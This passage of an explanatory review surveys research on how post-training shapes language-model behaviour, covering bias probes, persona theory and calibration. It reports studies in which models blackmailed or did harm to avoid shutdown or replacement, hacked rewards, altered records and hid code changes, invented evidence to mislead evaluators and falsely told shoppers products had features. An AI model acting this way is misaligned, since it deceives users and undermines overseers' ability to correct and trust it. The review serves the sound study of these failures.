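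In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías compared two other assistants, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, and found that a user's stated identity and a user's dialect affected the answers in different ways. They signalled each dialect with a single invented instruction, so the result may not hold for natural speech. They also cite earlier work in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English, which would mean that preference training can add to the prejudice as well as fail to remove it. Both 2026 studies show that dialect bias is present after post-training, but neither compared an assistant with its base model, so they don't show which stage of training the bias came from.

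### Toxic language in GPT-2

All of these tests depend on the model's output or the probabilities behind it. To find out what training does deeper inside the model, researchers compare the model before and after training. They look at its weights, which training changes, and its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a particular text.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, carried out an early and influential study of this kind on GPT-2 medium, a small model that was already old. They first trained a linear probe. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and tries to predict some property of the text:

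P(toxic) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. If a probe this simple succeeds, the activations must contain the information in an accessible form, and w gives the direction in which they move as text becomes more toxic. Lee and colleagues trained their probe on about 500,000 online comments, and it classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly.

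Next they looked for the parts of the model that push in this direction. Each layer of GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 units, or neurons, and adds to the model's running state the sum

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

A neuron's vector v is a fixed part of the weights and makes certain words more likely. Its activation m depends on the text so far and sets how strongly the neuron acts. The researchers selected the 128 vectors closest to the toxic direction, many of which promoted swear words or insults.

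They then ran DPO on pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic. They used no SFT stage, so any change came from preference training. The average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, yet the weights hardly changed. Every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic vectors were also practically the same as before, but they were activated less because many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the running state away from the regions that trigger these neurons. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

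Later work confirmed that the weights barely change but corrected the rest of the explanation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 medium and three newer base models. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO values and measured how far toxicity fell. This reproduced 23.9% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. Slightly over half of the neurons moved the model's internal state away from toxicity, the others moved it towards toxicity, and the net effect was lower toxicity.

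The similar weights found in the work on GPT-2 are weak evidence that preference training is superficial, because the same small changes more than halved the toxicity and involved neurons throughout the model. People still often cite that work as proof, alongside the finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training acts mostly on the opening words. The retained vectors show that the model could still produce insults, but they are much weaker evidence of how readily it would do so. A model also needs some representation of insults to recognise or moderate them.

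### Partisanship in Llama 3.1

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) makes a similar argument about politics. Tam compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, the assistant Meta made from it, and concluded that RLHF had left the model's partisan structure intact but disconnected it from what the model writes.

The study relies on a probe from earlier work, trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to tell Republicans from Democrats. It reads the Instruct model's activations at layer 18 of 32. Given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, it scores the Republican tweet higher 93.5% of the time. The partisan score of any text is then

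s = h · w

where h is the text's 4,096 activations at that layer and w is the direction that the probe learned. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

Tam gave both models the beginnings of 84 sentences on contested issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The Instruct model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and set out arguments about abortion from various perspectives. The two models gave similar advice on cooking a steak and had almost the same score.

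To look at the activations in more detail, Tam used a sparse autoencoder. Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one takes part in representing many things. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of only a few of them:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + a constant

Each d is a feature's direction, and each z is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features. Tam's dictionary held 32,768 features and allowed 64 to be active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most. Tam found five features with recognisable political content, including progressive advocacy and attacks on Joe Biden.

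| Measure over the 84 prompts | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest partisan score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different features active | 706 | 244 |
| The five political features | Active now and then | Never active |

After post-training, the range of scores was less than a quarter as wide, and the Instruct model used about a third as many features. On a typical prompt, the two models shared only 18 of their 64 active features. Post-training therefore changed how the model processes these prompts well before it produces the first word of the answer.

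It is less certain that the scores measure partisanship. The probe was trained on the Instruct model, so it found the direction that separates the parties in that model. The base model may separate them along a different direction, in which case its scores partly measure something else. Tam acknowledges in a footnote that the base model's scores should not be read as partisan, but the main text repeatedly matches them with left- or right-leaning completions.

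The size of the scores is another reason for caution. Republican tweets averaged 0.080, with a standard deviation of 0.097. The base model's highest score, for a prompt about the conservative Heritage Foundation, is about 12 standard deviations above that average. This prompt also widens the base model's range considerably, although without it the base model's standard deviation would still be nearly three times the Instruct model's. The Instruct model's average of 0.169 is further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, even though its answers were balanced.

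Tam traces part of this offset to a feature that responds to formal writing with numbered points, which was more common in the Republican tweets, so the probe evidently picks up style as well as party. Most of the offset, 0.114, comes from the autoencoder's constant, which Tam attributes to the average position of the congressional tweets. But that average has to lie between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080, so it can't fully explain the 0.114.

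The format of the prompts may also have contributed. The Instruct model tended to start a new sentence where the base model continued the one it was given, as an assistant does when it receives text as a user's message. If the prompts were formatted as user messages and Tam took the activations at the end of each, all 84 would have ended with the same formatting, which alone would make the scores and features more alike.

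The finding about the five political features is also weaker than it looks, because they were rarely active in the base model. The one that Tam associates with social justice responded to six prompts, three of which were about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

Even with a perfect probe, the comparison would cover all of Meta's post-training, which Tam calls "RLHF". To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would need to repeat the measurements at each training stage of a model such as Tülu 3, with a separate probe for each stage. Tam also notes that the results come from a single model and may not hold for others.

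### Representing a view and holding it

Even if later work confirms Tam's main claim and finds the same partisan direction in a model before and after RLHF, that wouldn't show that the model is partisan underneath. A political reporter has to be able to tell a Republican speech from a Democratic one to report on either fairly. An assistant that presents both sides of an argument about abortion likewise has to keep track of which side each point belongs to, so training that erased the distinction would make it worse at giving a balanced account.

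*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) interprets such directions this way, as part of a mapping from a context to the beliefs plausible in it. The base model's completions fit this description. It opposed Medicare for All like a conservative campaigner and defended abortion rights like a progressive one. It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation in the foundation's voice and one about the American Civil Liberties Union in the first person plural. No single party holds all these positions. The base model had no consistent opinion for training to hide, as the image of a mask would suggest. It tended to adopt whatever voice the prompt implied, and the Instruct model did so much less.

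Weakening a representation may even make a bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) tested a base model and its aligned version on word associations, in which an unbiased model would match "black" with negative words half the time. The base model did so 64.1% of the time and the aligned model 91.4%, although alignment had reduced the bias in its explicit statements. The paper attributes this to ambiguous prompts, which led the aligned model to treat "black" and "white" as colours rather than races, so it did not avoid negative associations. When the prompts included names associated with race, the figure fell to 38.5%. Some of the 91.4% may reflect the gloomy associations of black as a colour rather than an attitude to people. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a model that represents race less strongly must be less prejudiced.

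A disposition is a tendency to act, so the evidence for one has to come from what the model does. By this standard, the dialect studies are more troubling than the probes. When GPT-2 was prompted about what a certain kind of speaker "tends to be", it was probably predicting other people's stereotypes. That explanation is less persuasive for an assistant that gives a lower rating to one of two tweets with the same meaning, because the lower rating is itself unequal treatment. An applicant whom such a system ranked lower would be just as disadvantaged if the model were only predicting prejudice.

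The political studies here include no test quite as direct. Tests that force a model to agree or disagree with a statement usually find answers left of centre, while Tam's open-ended prompts produced balanced ones. Tam suggests that the forced format creates the lean, because a model can't say that there are arguments on both sides. It is equally possible that balanced prose conceals a lean that the forced choice reveals. A political version of the matched-guise test could help decide between these explanations. It would give the model the same essay to grade or the same complaint to assess, changing only the writer's apparent party.

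## Whether trained behaviour carries over to new situations

Saying that a model has a disposition means predicting what it will do in situations its training didn't cover. An honest person doesn't need separate lessons in honesty for tax returns, job interviews and card games. A model that treats people fairly only in the kinds of conversation its developers trained it on has learned habits limited to those conversations, much like the assistants that spoke well of African Americans but linked their dialect with bad traits. Its behaviour in training can't show whether it has learned a habit or a disposition, because both receive the same reward there.

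In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that models given the same fine-tuning can behave differently in new situations. They fine-tuned two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these tastes by the value of affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American culture. After the fine-tuning, a test about cheese alone would not have distinguished the two copies, but the first favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

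### A character or a mask

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give one account of what carries over. All three work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and they present the idea as a summary of earlier thinking by many people. In their account, a base model has to learn how all sorts of people and fictional characters speak and act in order to predict text well. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. The finished system's behaviour follows mostly from that character's traits.

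This implies that training a model to answer x with y should make it more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Models trained to use archaic names for birds, for example, later said that the United States has 38 states, as it did for part of the nineteenth century. A person who used those names would probably have lived at that time. Marks and colleagues also cite research on models' internal activations, which found that the direction distinguishing the Assistant from other characters already exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

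If they are right, training a model to speak differently changes which character it simulates, and the model takes on that character's other traits as well. Speech and disposition would then be less separate than the critics suppose.

The critics' objection fits better with a popular cartoon of a shoggoth, an alien creature with tentacles, wearing a friendly mask. The cartoon represents the view that the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. Marks and colleagues contrast this with an "operating system" view, in which the model runs the simulation of the Assistant but has no goals of its own. They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters has that aim.

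Researchers tested how far the Assistant's preferences extend by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant an easy question about dice, and tails meant a request for help with mass poisoning. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, Claude generally favoured the outcome that led to the task it prefers, while its base model chose that outcome about 50% of the time.

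Here the model was completing the user's words, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. This counts against the view that training only prescribes what the Assistant says. But Marks and colleagues accept that it doesn't settle whether the Assistant is a mask worn by some other creature or a character the model simulates. A creature behind the mask could have picked up the same preferences, or the Assistant's traits could be affecting everything the model writes. Their theory is also hard to refute. When an assistant insists that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, they attribute the mistake to a model simulating a competent character badly, and it isn't obvious what behaviour they couldn't explain this way.

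### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour elsewhere

If post-training produced a single stable character, an assistant that behaves well in conversation should also behave well in other work. *RL creates split personas*, a 2026 essay, argues that further reinforcement learning works against a single character. The essay reports no new experiments, and its author calls the argument "far from being proven".

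The argument starts from a training task that rewards some misconduct, such as cheating on an automatically scored test. The reward teaches the model both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in tasks like this one. Training on other tasks undoes much of the general lesson but leaves part of the specific one.

Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's tendency to cheat in any setting is the sum of a general part and a part specific to that setting, all starting at zero. Rewarding cheating in coding tasks raises the general and coding parts by 1 each, so the tendency to cheat in coding becomes 2. Chat training that penalises cheating then lowers the general and chat parts by 1 each. The tendency falls to 1 in coding and −1 in chat, so a developer who tested the model only in chat would think the problem was solved.

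The essay concludes that alignment training, however extensive, may not be enough while other training keeps rewarding misconduct. It also considers a rival explanation, in which the model has one consistent character that tries to please whatever is grading it, and says each explanation could account for some cases. One commenter adds that models caught in the middle of cheating often answer honestly when asked whether they are doing what they should. This evidence is only anecdotal, but if it holds up, the well-behaved character is easy to bring back.

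Some experiments fit the argument. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), in which a misaligned model still misbehaved in some contexts after RLHF. Dubiński and colleagues also made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on a narrow set of bad examples, then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The retrained model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but the rate was about ten times higher when they asked the same questions in a format that resembled the bad examples.

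The higher rate was only 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs), so the exact ratio means little. The repair also used SFT, so the result shows that a bad habit can survive later training, but RLHF might do better or worse at removing it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes more directly where RLHF fell short. Anthropic tests its models on fictional dilemmas in agentic tasks, where a model acts by itself with tools such as email. In some of them, the model can avoid being shut down by doing something plainly unethical, and the Claude 4 models sometimes did so. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average across three of these agentic tests. At the time, the great majority of the data that trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat RLHF without tools.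 Kutasov and colleagues write that this had been enough for models used mostly for chat but was not enough for agents.

They considered whether the training had encouraged this behaviour and concluded that it had mostly failed to carry over to these situations. The model then relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs act in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

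Part of the gap came from superficial features of the setting. Anthropic took the chat prompts it used for harmlessness training and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools. Reinforcement learning on a mix that included these prompts still improved its scores on the agentic tests slightly but significantly faster than training on plain chat prompts did.

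Bad habits can be just as narrow. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. The habit spread only to a limited extent beyond coding tasks, and the researchers found practically no other misbehaviour. They describe what the model learned as context-dependent strategies "rather than a general disposition".

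### Training that carried over

RLHF on chat left a gap, but other training has closed much of it. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 further on several datasets and compared the results. Some datasets contained invented dilemmas much like those in the tests, with responses that avoided the harmful option. Another contained only conversations in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma they faced, so the model had no tools and nothing of its own at stake.

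| Further training | Harmful choices in the agentic tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the right action and ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the model also explained its choice in ethical terms helped much more. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the model trained on them also did best in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Nearly all of the benefit from these conversations depended on a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer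 to agree more closely with its constitution, the document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

When the researchers selected examples by their score from the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, the result was even worse than the 15% they got by checking only for the right action. They believe this reward model was poor at scoring how proper the behaviour was in such situations. If so, more RLHF with the same reward model would probably not have closed the gap.

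Li and colleagues obtained a similar result on two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 32B. They wrote a specification of how a model should think about being shut down or replaced, and trained the models on documents that discussed it. They then fine-tuned the models on conversations consisting of a single question and answer. The test put each model in charge of a company's email, where it could discover that the company might replace it and could do harm to prevent this. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

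The documents mattered less when there was plenty of other training. Qwen3 came close to zero without them when it was trained on far more conversations that included reasoning. Li and colleagues compared a specification of five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that split them into many detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing a model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify doing harm. The rate of such reinterpretation in Qwen2.5 fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

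These results are strong evidence against the claim that training on conversations can only affect conversation. They are weaker evidence of a general disposition to behave well, because the training and the tests shared a theme even where they differed greatly in form. Li and colleagues' specification dealt with self-preservation, which is what their test measured. The users in Anthropic's advice data were tempted to break rules or escape oversight, as the model is in the dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. In a later study of other simulated workplaces, Anthropic again found concerning behaviour, including agents altering records and hiding a change to code.

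Most of the successful training was also supervised fine-tuning or training on documents. Kutasov and colleagues say that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning when the rewards were right, and that the benefits of the documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. This suggests that data and rewards matter more than the algorithm, though all of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic's own models.

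### Character training

Some developers now try to train a character directly. Lambert defines character training as the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality, values and manner, and notes that little public research on it existed by mid-2026. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert co-authored, presented the first open version. It is especially useful here because its first stage was preference training.

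The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one. They then trained three small assistants, the largest with 8 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage used DPO, with a larger model's in-character answers as preferred and the assistant's ordinary answers as rejected. The second used SFT on 12,000 texts in which the assistant described itself or talked to a copy of itself.

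To test whether the character was more than role-play, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any act and answer as their real selves, then used a classifier to identify the character from the answer. On average, the classifier was right more often for the trained models than for models that were only given a description of the character in their instructions, which often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. In another test, the original model answered a question in its usual way, and the trained model continued after the user wrote "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) was between 0.66 and 0.84 after DPO alone and between 0.86 and 0.95 after DPO and SFT. Preference training alone therefore produced a character that usually persisted when the context changed, and SFT made it more robust.

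The training also affected traits that the researchers hadn't mentioned. They repeatedly told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, had another model guess its choice, and ranked about 150 traits by how often the model chose them. The written statements described only desirable traits for each character, but the models also came to avoid their opposites. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training for the loving character.

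This evidence is arguably still all about style. Maiya and colleagues write that character training changes manner more than content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, every character they show declined to help, each in its own voice. The test was also somewhat circular, because the model that guessed the traits had written the preferred answers for DPO. None of the tests had the models do anything except talk.

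The malicious character's behaviour is harder to explain as a change in style. Its statements encouraged plausible but misleading advice, and many of its training answers were subtly wrong. On multiple-choice tests, where tone cannot affect the score, the Llama version fell from 45.9% to 34.1% on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and from 67.4% to 53.9% on MMLU, which covers academic knowledge. The loving version lost only 0.5 and 2.1 points. Maiya and colleagues suggest that the malicious model was giving wrong answers by design. Training on false answers may instead have damaged its recall of facts, and the Qwen version lost almost nothing on MMLU. Still, all three malicious models lost at least eight points on TruthfulQA, so training on conversations also changed which answers they chose on a multiple-choice test.

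### What models say about themselves

Prescribed speech is most literal when a model is trained in what to say about itself. A developer who wants an assistant to deny having feelings can reward denials, and the reward model will score them without any information about whether they are true. If training makes a model deny having feelings 99% of the time whether or not it has any, users cannot learn from a denial whether it does.

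Claims to have feelings are no more reliable. Marks and colleagues report that when Claude was asked why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". They also report that a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Presumably no developer trained it to say this. The training text includes many people's descriptions of their own bodies and clothes, and people describe their emotions at least as often. An assistant that expresses frustration may be copying them in the same way.

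Training a model to deny feelings could also have side effects because, under the persona selection model, it changes how the model represents the character who gives the denial. If the model otherwise represents the Assistant as much like a human, it may come to represent the Assistant as having feelings and hiding them, and so simulate a more deceptive character. Marks and colleagues worry that a model trained to deny having moral status could likewise come to simulate a character that resents its developer. One alternative they list is a stock reply that the question is open and that the developer trained the model to give this answer. These concerns are based on their theory, and they report no experiment on trained denials.

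Related experiments show that statements about a model can change how it acts. In a 2023 study that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never shown it an example of Pangolin's responses. Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental models on varying amounts of text about Claude's constitution. Models whose answers to open questions about their values were closer to the constitution tended to resort to blackmail less often, but the answers may only indicate how much of the text each model had received.

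Outside such controlled comparisons, models' self-descriptions are a poor guide to their behaviour. Maiya and colleagues avoided them for this reason. They cited research in which models' self-reports matched people's impressions of them only weakly, and in which instructions to adopt a personality changed the self-reports more than the behaviour. Self-descriptions can also depend on the wording of the question. After training on the constitution, Anthropic's models reported different beliefs when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and Kutasov and colleagues found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5.

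## When a model's claims depart from its own estimates

Nobody can yet check a model's claim to have feelings, but researchers can check its claims about a product or a passage of text against the facts. They can also compare those claims with the model's own estimates, which are the probabilities it gives when they ask it directly whether a claim is true. Critics argue that RLHF makes a model's claims match its estimates less closely.

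A reward for approval could make a model's claims depart from its own estimates. Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a laptop has a certain port, and can answer a customer's question about it with "yes" or "I don't know". Annotators approve every true "yes" and half of the "I don't know" answers. If they catch every false "yes", they approve "yes" only 30% of the time, and training favours "I don't know". If they catch one false "yes" in four, they approve "yes" 82.5% of the time, and training favours "yes". If they never check, they always approve "yes", and the model's estimate has no effect on the reward.

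Fabricated references fit this pattern. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking the references distinguishes an answer that is sourced from one that merely looks sourced, and that preference training skips this check because it is expensive. Preference training can reward flattery for similar reasons, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

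### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to say the opposite. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned this distinction into a measure. For each of many statements, they record the model's internal probability p that it is true and its explicit claim y, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is then

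BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between p and y, μ₁ is the average probability for statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the probabilities, and q is the share of claims that are "true". The index is near 0 when the claims follow the estimates closely and near 1 when the two are almost unrelated.

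A model might give four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. If it claims that the first two are true and the other two are false, μ₁ is 0.85, μ₀ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.304, so r is about 0.99.

| Claims about the four statements | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |

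The last row describes a consistent liar, who scores as low as an honest speaker because the liar's claims still depend on the estimates. The two differ only in the sign of the correlation.

Liang and colleagues tested two models as assistants in a virtual shop. A customer who could see only the prices of three products asked about a feature, such as a television's type of screen. The assistant also had a description of each product. The researchers varied the cheapest product's description so that it confirmed the feature, ruled it out or didn't mention it. Another language model then classified what the assistant had told the customer. The table gives the share of answers in which the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

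| Product description | Llama 3 8B before | Llama 3 8B after | Llama 2 7B before | Llama 2 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Doesn't say | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In one conversation, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, which the description of the cheapest microwave didn't mention. Before the training, the assistant pointed this out and recommended a different one. After the training, it said that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

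The index rose by 0.285. A separate measure of how strongly the claims depended on the descriptions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. The claims still depended partly on the facts, since Llama 3 claimed the feature less often when the product lacked it than when the product had it.

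### How far the index can be trusted

The index is undefined if a model answers "yes" to everything, because there are no "no" answers to average. A seller who promises every customer everything therefore gets no score, although this is surely indifference to truth. The example of yes, yes, yes, no is also ambiguous, because the model may be saying "yes" whenever its estimate is above 0.25. Its claims would then follow its estimates perfectly, yet they score 0.34. A rise in the index can therefore mean that the model has lowered its standard for making a claim, which is a fault but not quite indifference.

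The index is least informative when the model's estimates hardly vary. Liang and colleagues report a score of 0.987 for GPT-4o on another set of tests, which used only cases in which the assistant's instructions stated a drawback, such as an investment fund's high risks, and checked whether the assistant disclosed it. If the model believed nearly all of these statements, its estimates would be too similar to correlate strongly with its claims, and it could score this high without disregarding the truth.

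The false claims in the shop are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the index, but the models that made them were trained on AI feedback, which is not RLHF in the strict sense. The models came from an earlier paper by much the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, made a purchase and chose the better of two conversations. It made that choice before finding out whether the product was suitable, so the experiment built in the condition under which approval should reward false claims. That makes it a good demonstration of the mechanism but a poor guide to how often the problem arises in commercial training, where annotators can sometimes look things up.

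The comparison seems to isolate the effect of preference training. The paper calls the starting models base models, but their sample answers already read like a polite assistant's, so they had probably been through earlier post-training.

The effect was much smaller outside the shop. Liang and colleagues used a judge model to look for four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. Across 2,400 scenarios with 100 other kinds of assistant, such as financial advisers and dating coaches, the four kinds rose by only about 8 to 10%. People agreed very little about which answers contained misleading language, although the judge model matched the majority in 70 to 90% of cases.

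### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the same mechanism with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task, first with SFT and then with PPO. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

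For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset, because they had noticed that evaluators usually tried a couple of simple tests. This reward correlated with people's judgements almost as well as those judgements did with one another (0.59 against 0.63). Because it came from automated tests, only the reading task used RLHF in the strict sense.

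| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the specialised reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so they had not become careless.

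The trained model was better at inventing evidence. When it argued for a wrong answer about open-access publishing, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. Its programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

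As a control, Wen and colleagues retrained the models with rewards only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test, which amounts to RLVR. The answers became more correct, and people accepted wrong ones far less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the explanations were often unconvincing, since the training had not rewarded them, and many evaluators said they were unsure. The control suggests that the problem comes from what is rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

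This study doesn't measure what the model itself estimated to be true, so it can't show that the model argued for answers it considered wrong. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs with a probe on the model's activations. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on their own model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* interprets such a result as a probe's failure to transfer from one task to another. That interpretation leaves open whether the model represents the difference internally.

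The results are now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward misleading answers. The software had cut the reading passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the right answer. A model can't learn to answer such examples correctly, but it can still learn to be persuasive. When they switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and made the setup somewhat more realistic, the misleading behaviour disappeared, though the model learned little that was useful. When they also fixed the bugs, the model appeared to become much more accurate.

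Chandna and colleagues reran only the reading task with the general reward model, so the other two results haven't been retested. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the control, in which rewarding correct answers did make the model more accurate. But the setting they reran is the closest of the three to ordinary RLHF, and people should no longer cite the original result there as proof that RLHF teaches models to mislead. Chandna and colleagues say they don't question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

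### Confidence after post-training

A model can also misrepresent its estimates by being too sure of them. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction tuning (a form of SFT) and RLHF both usually make calibration worse, even when they make answers more accurate.

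The formula for the ideal result of RLHF shows how this can happen. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, giving its favoured option a probability of 70% each time, and is right on 70 of them. The reward model always scores the favoured option one point higher, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies that option's odds by about 7.39, which raises its probability to about 95%. The model still gets 70 questions right but is now 95% confident, because its probabilities now reflect which answer scores best rather than which is likely to be true.

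A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's mean confidence and its share of correct answers. In this example, it rises from zero to about 0.25.

More recent results complicate the idea that base models are well calibrated until RLHF makes them less so. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tested several models on mathematics before RLVR and found calibration errors above 0.3 for all of them, mostly from overconfidence. RLVR made them even more overconfident, although no annotator was involved. Tülu 3's confident errors also peaked after RLVR. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth making. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites work by Kalai and colleagues showing that most benchmarks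 score answers this way, so developers have little reason to train models to admit ignorance.

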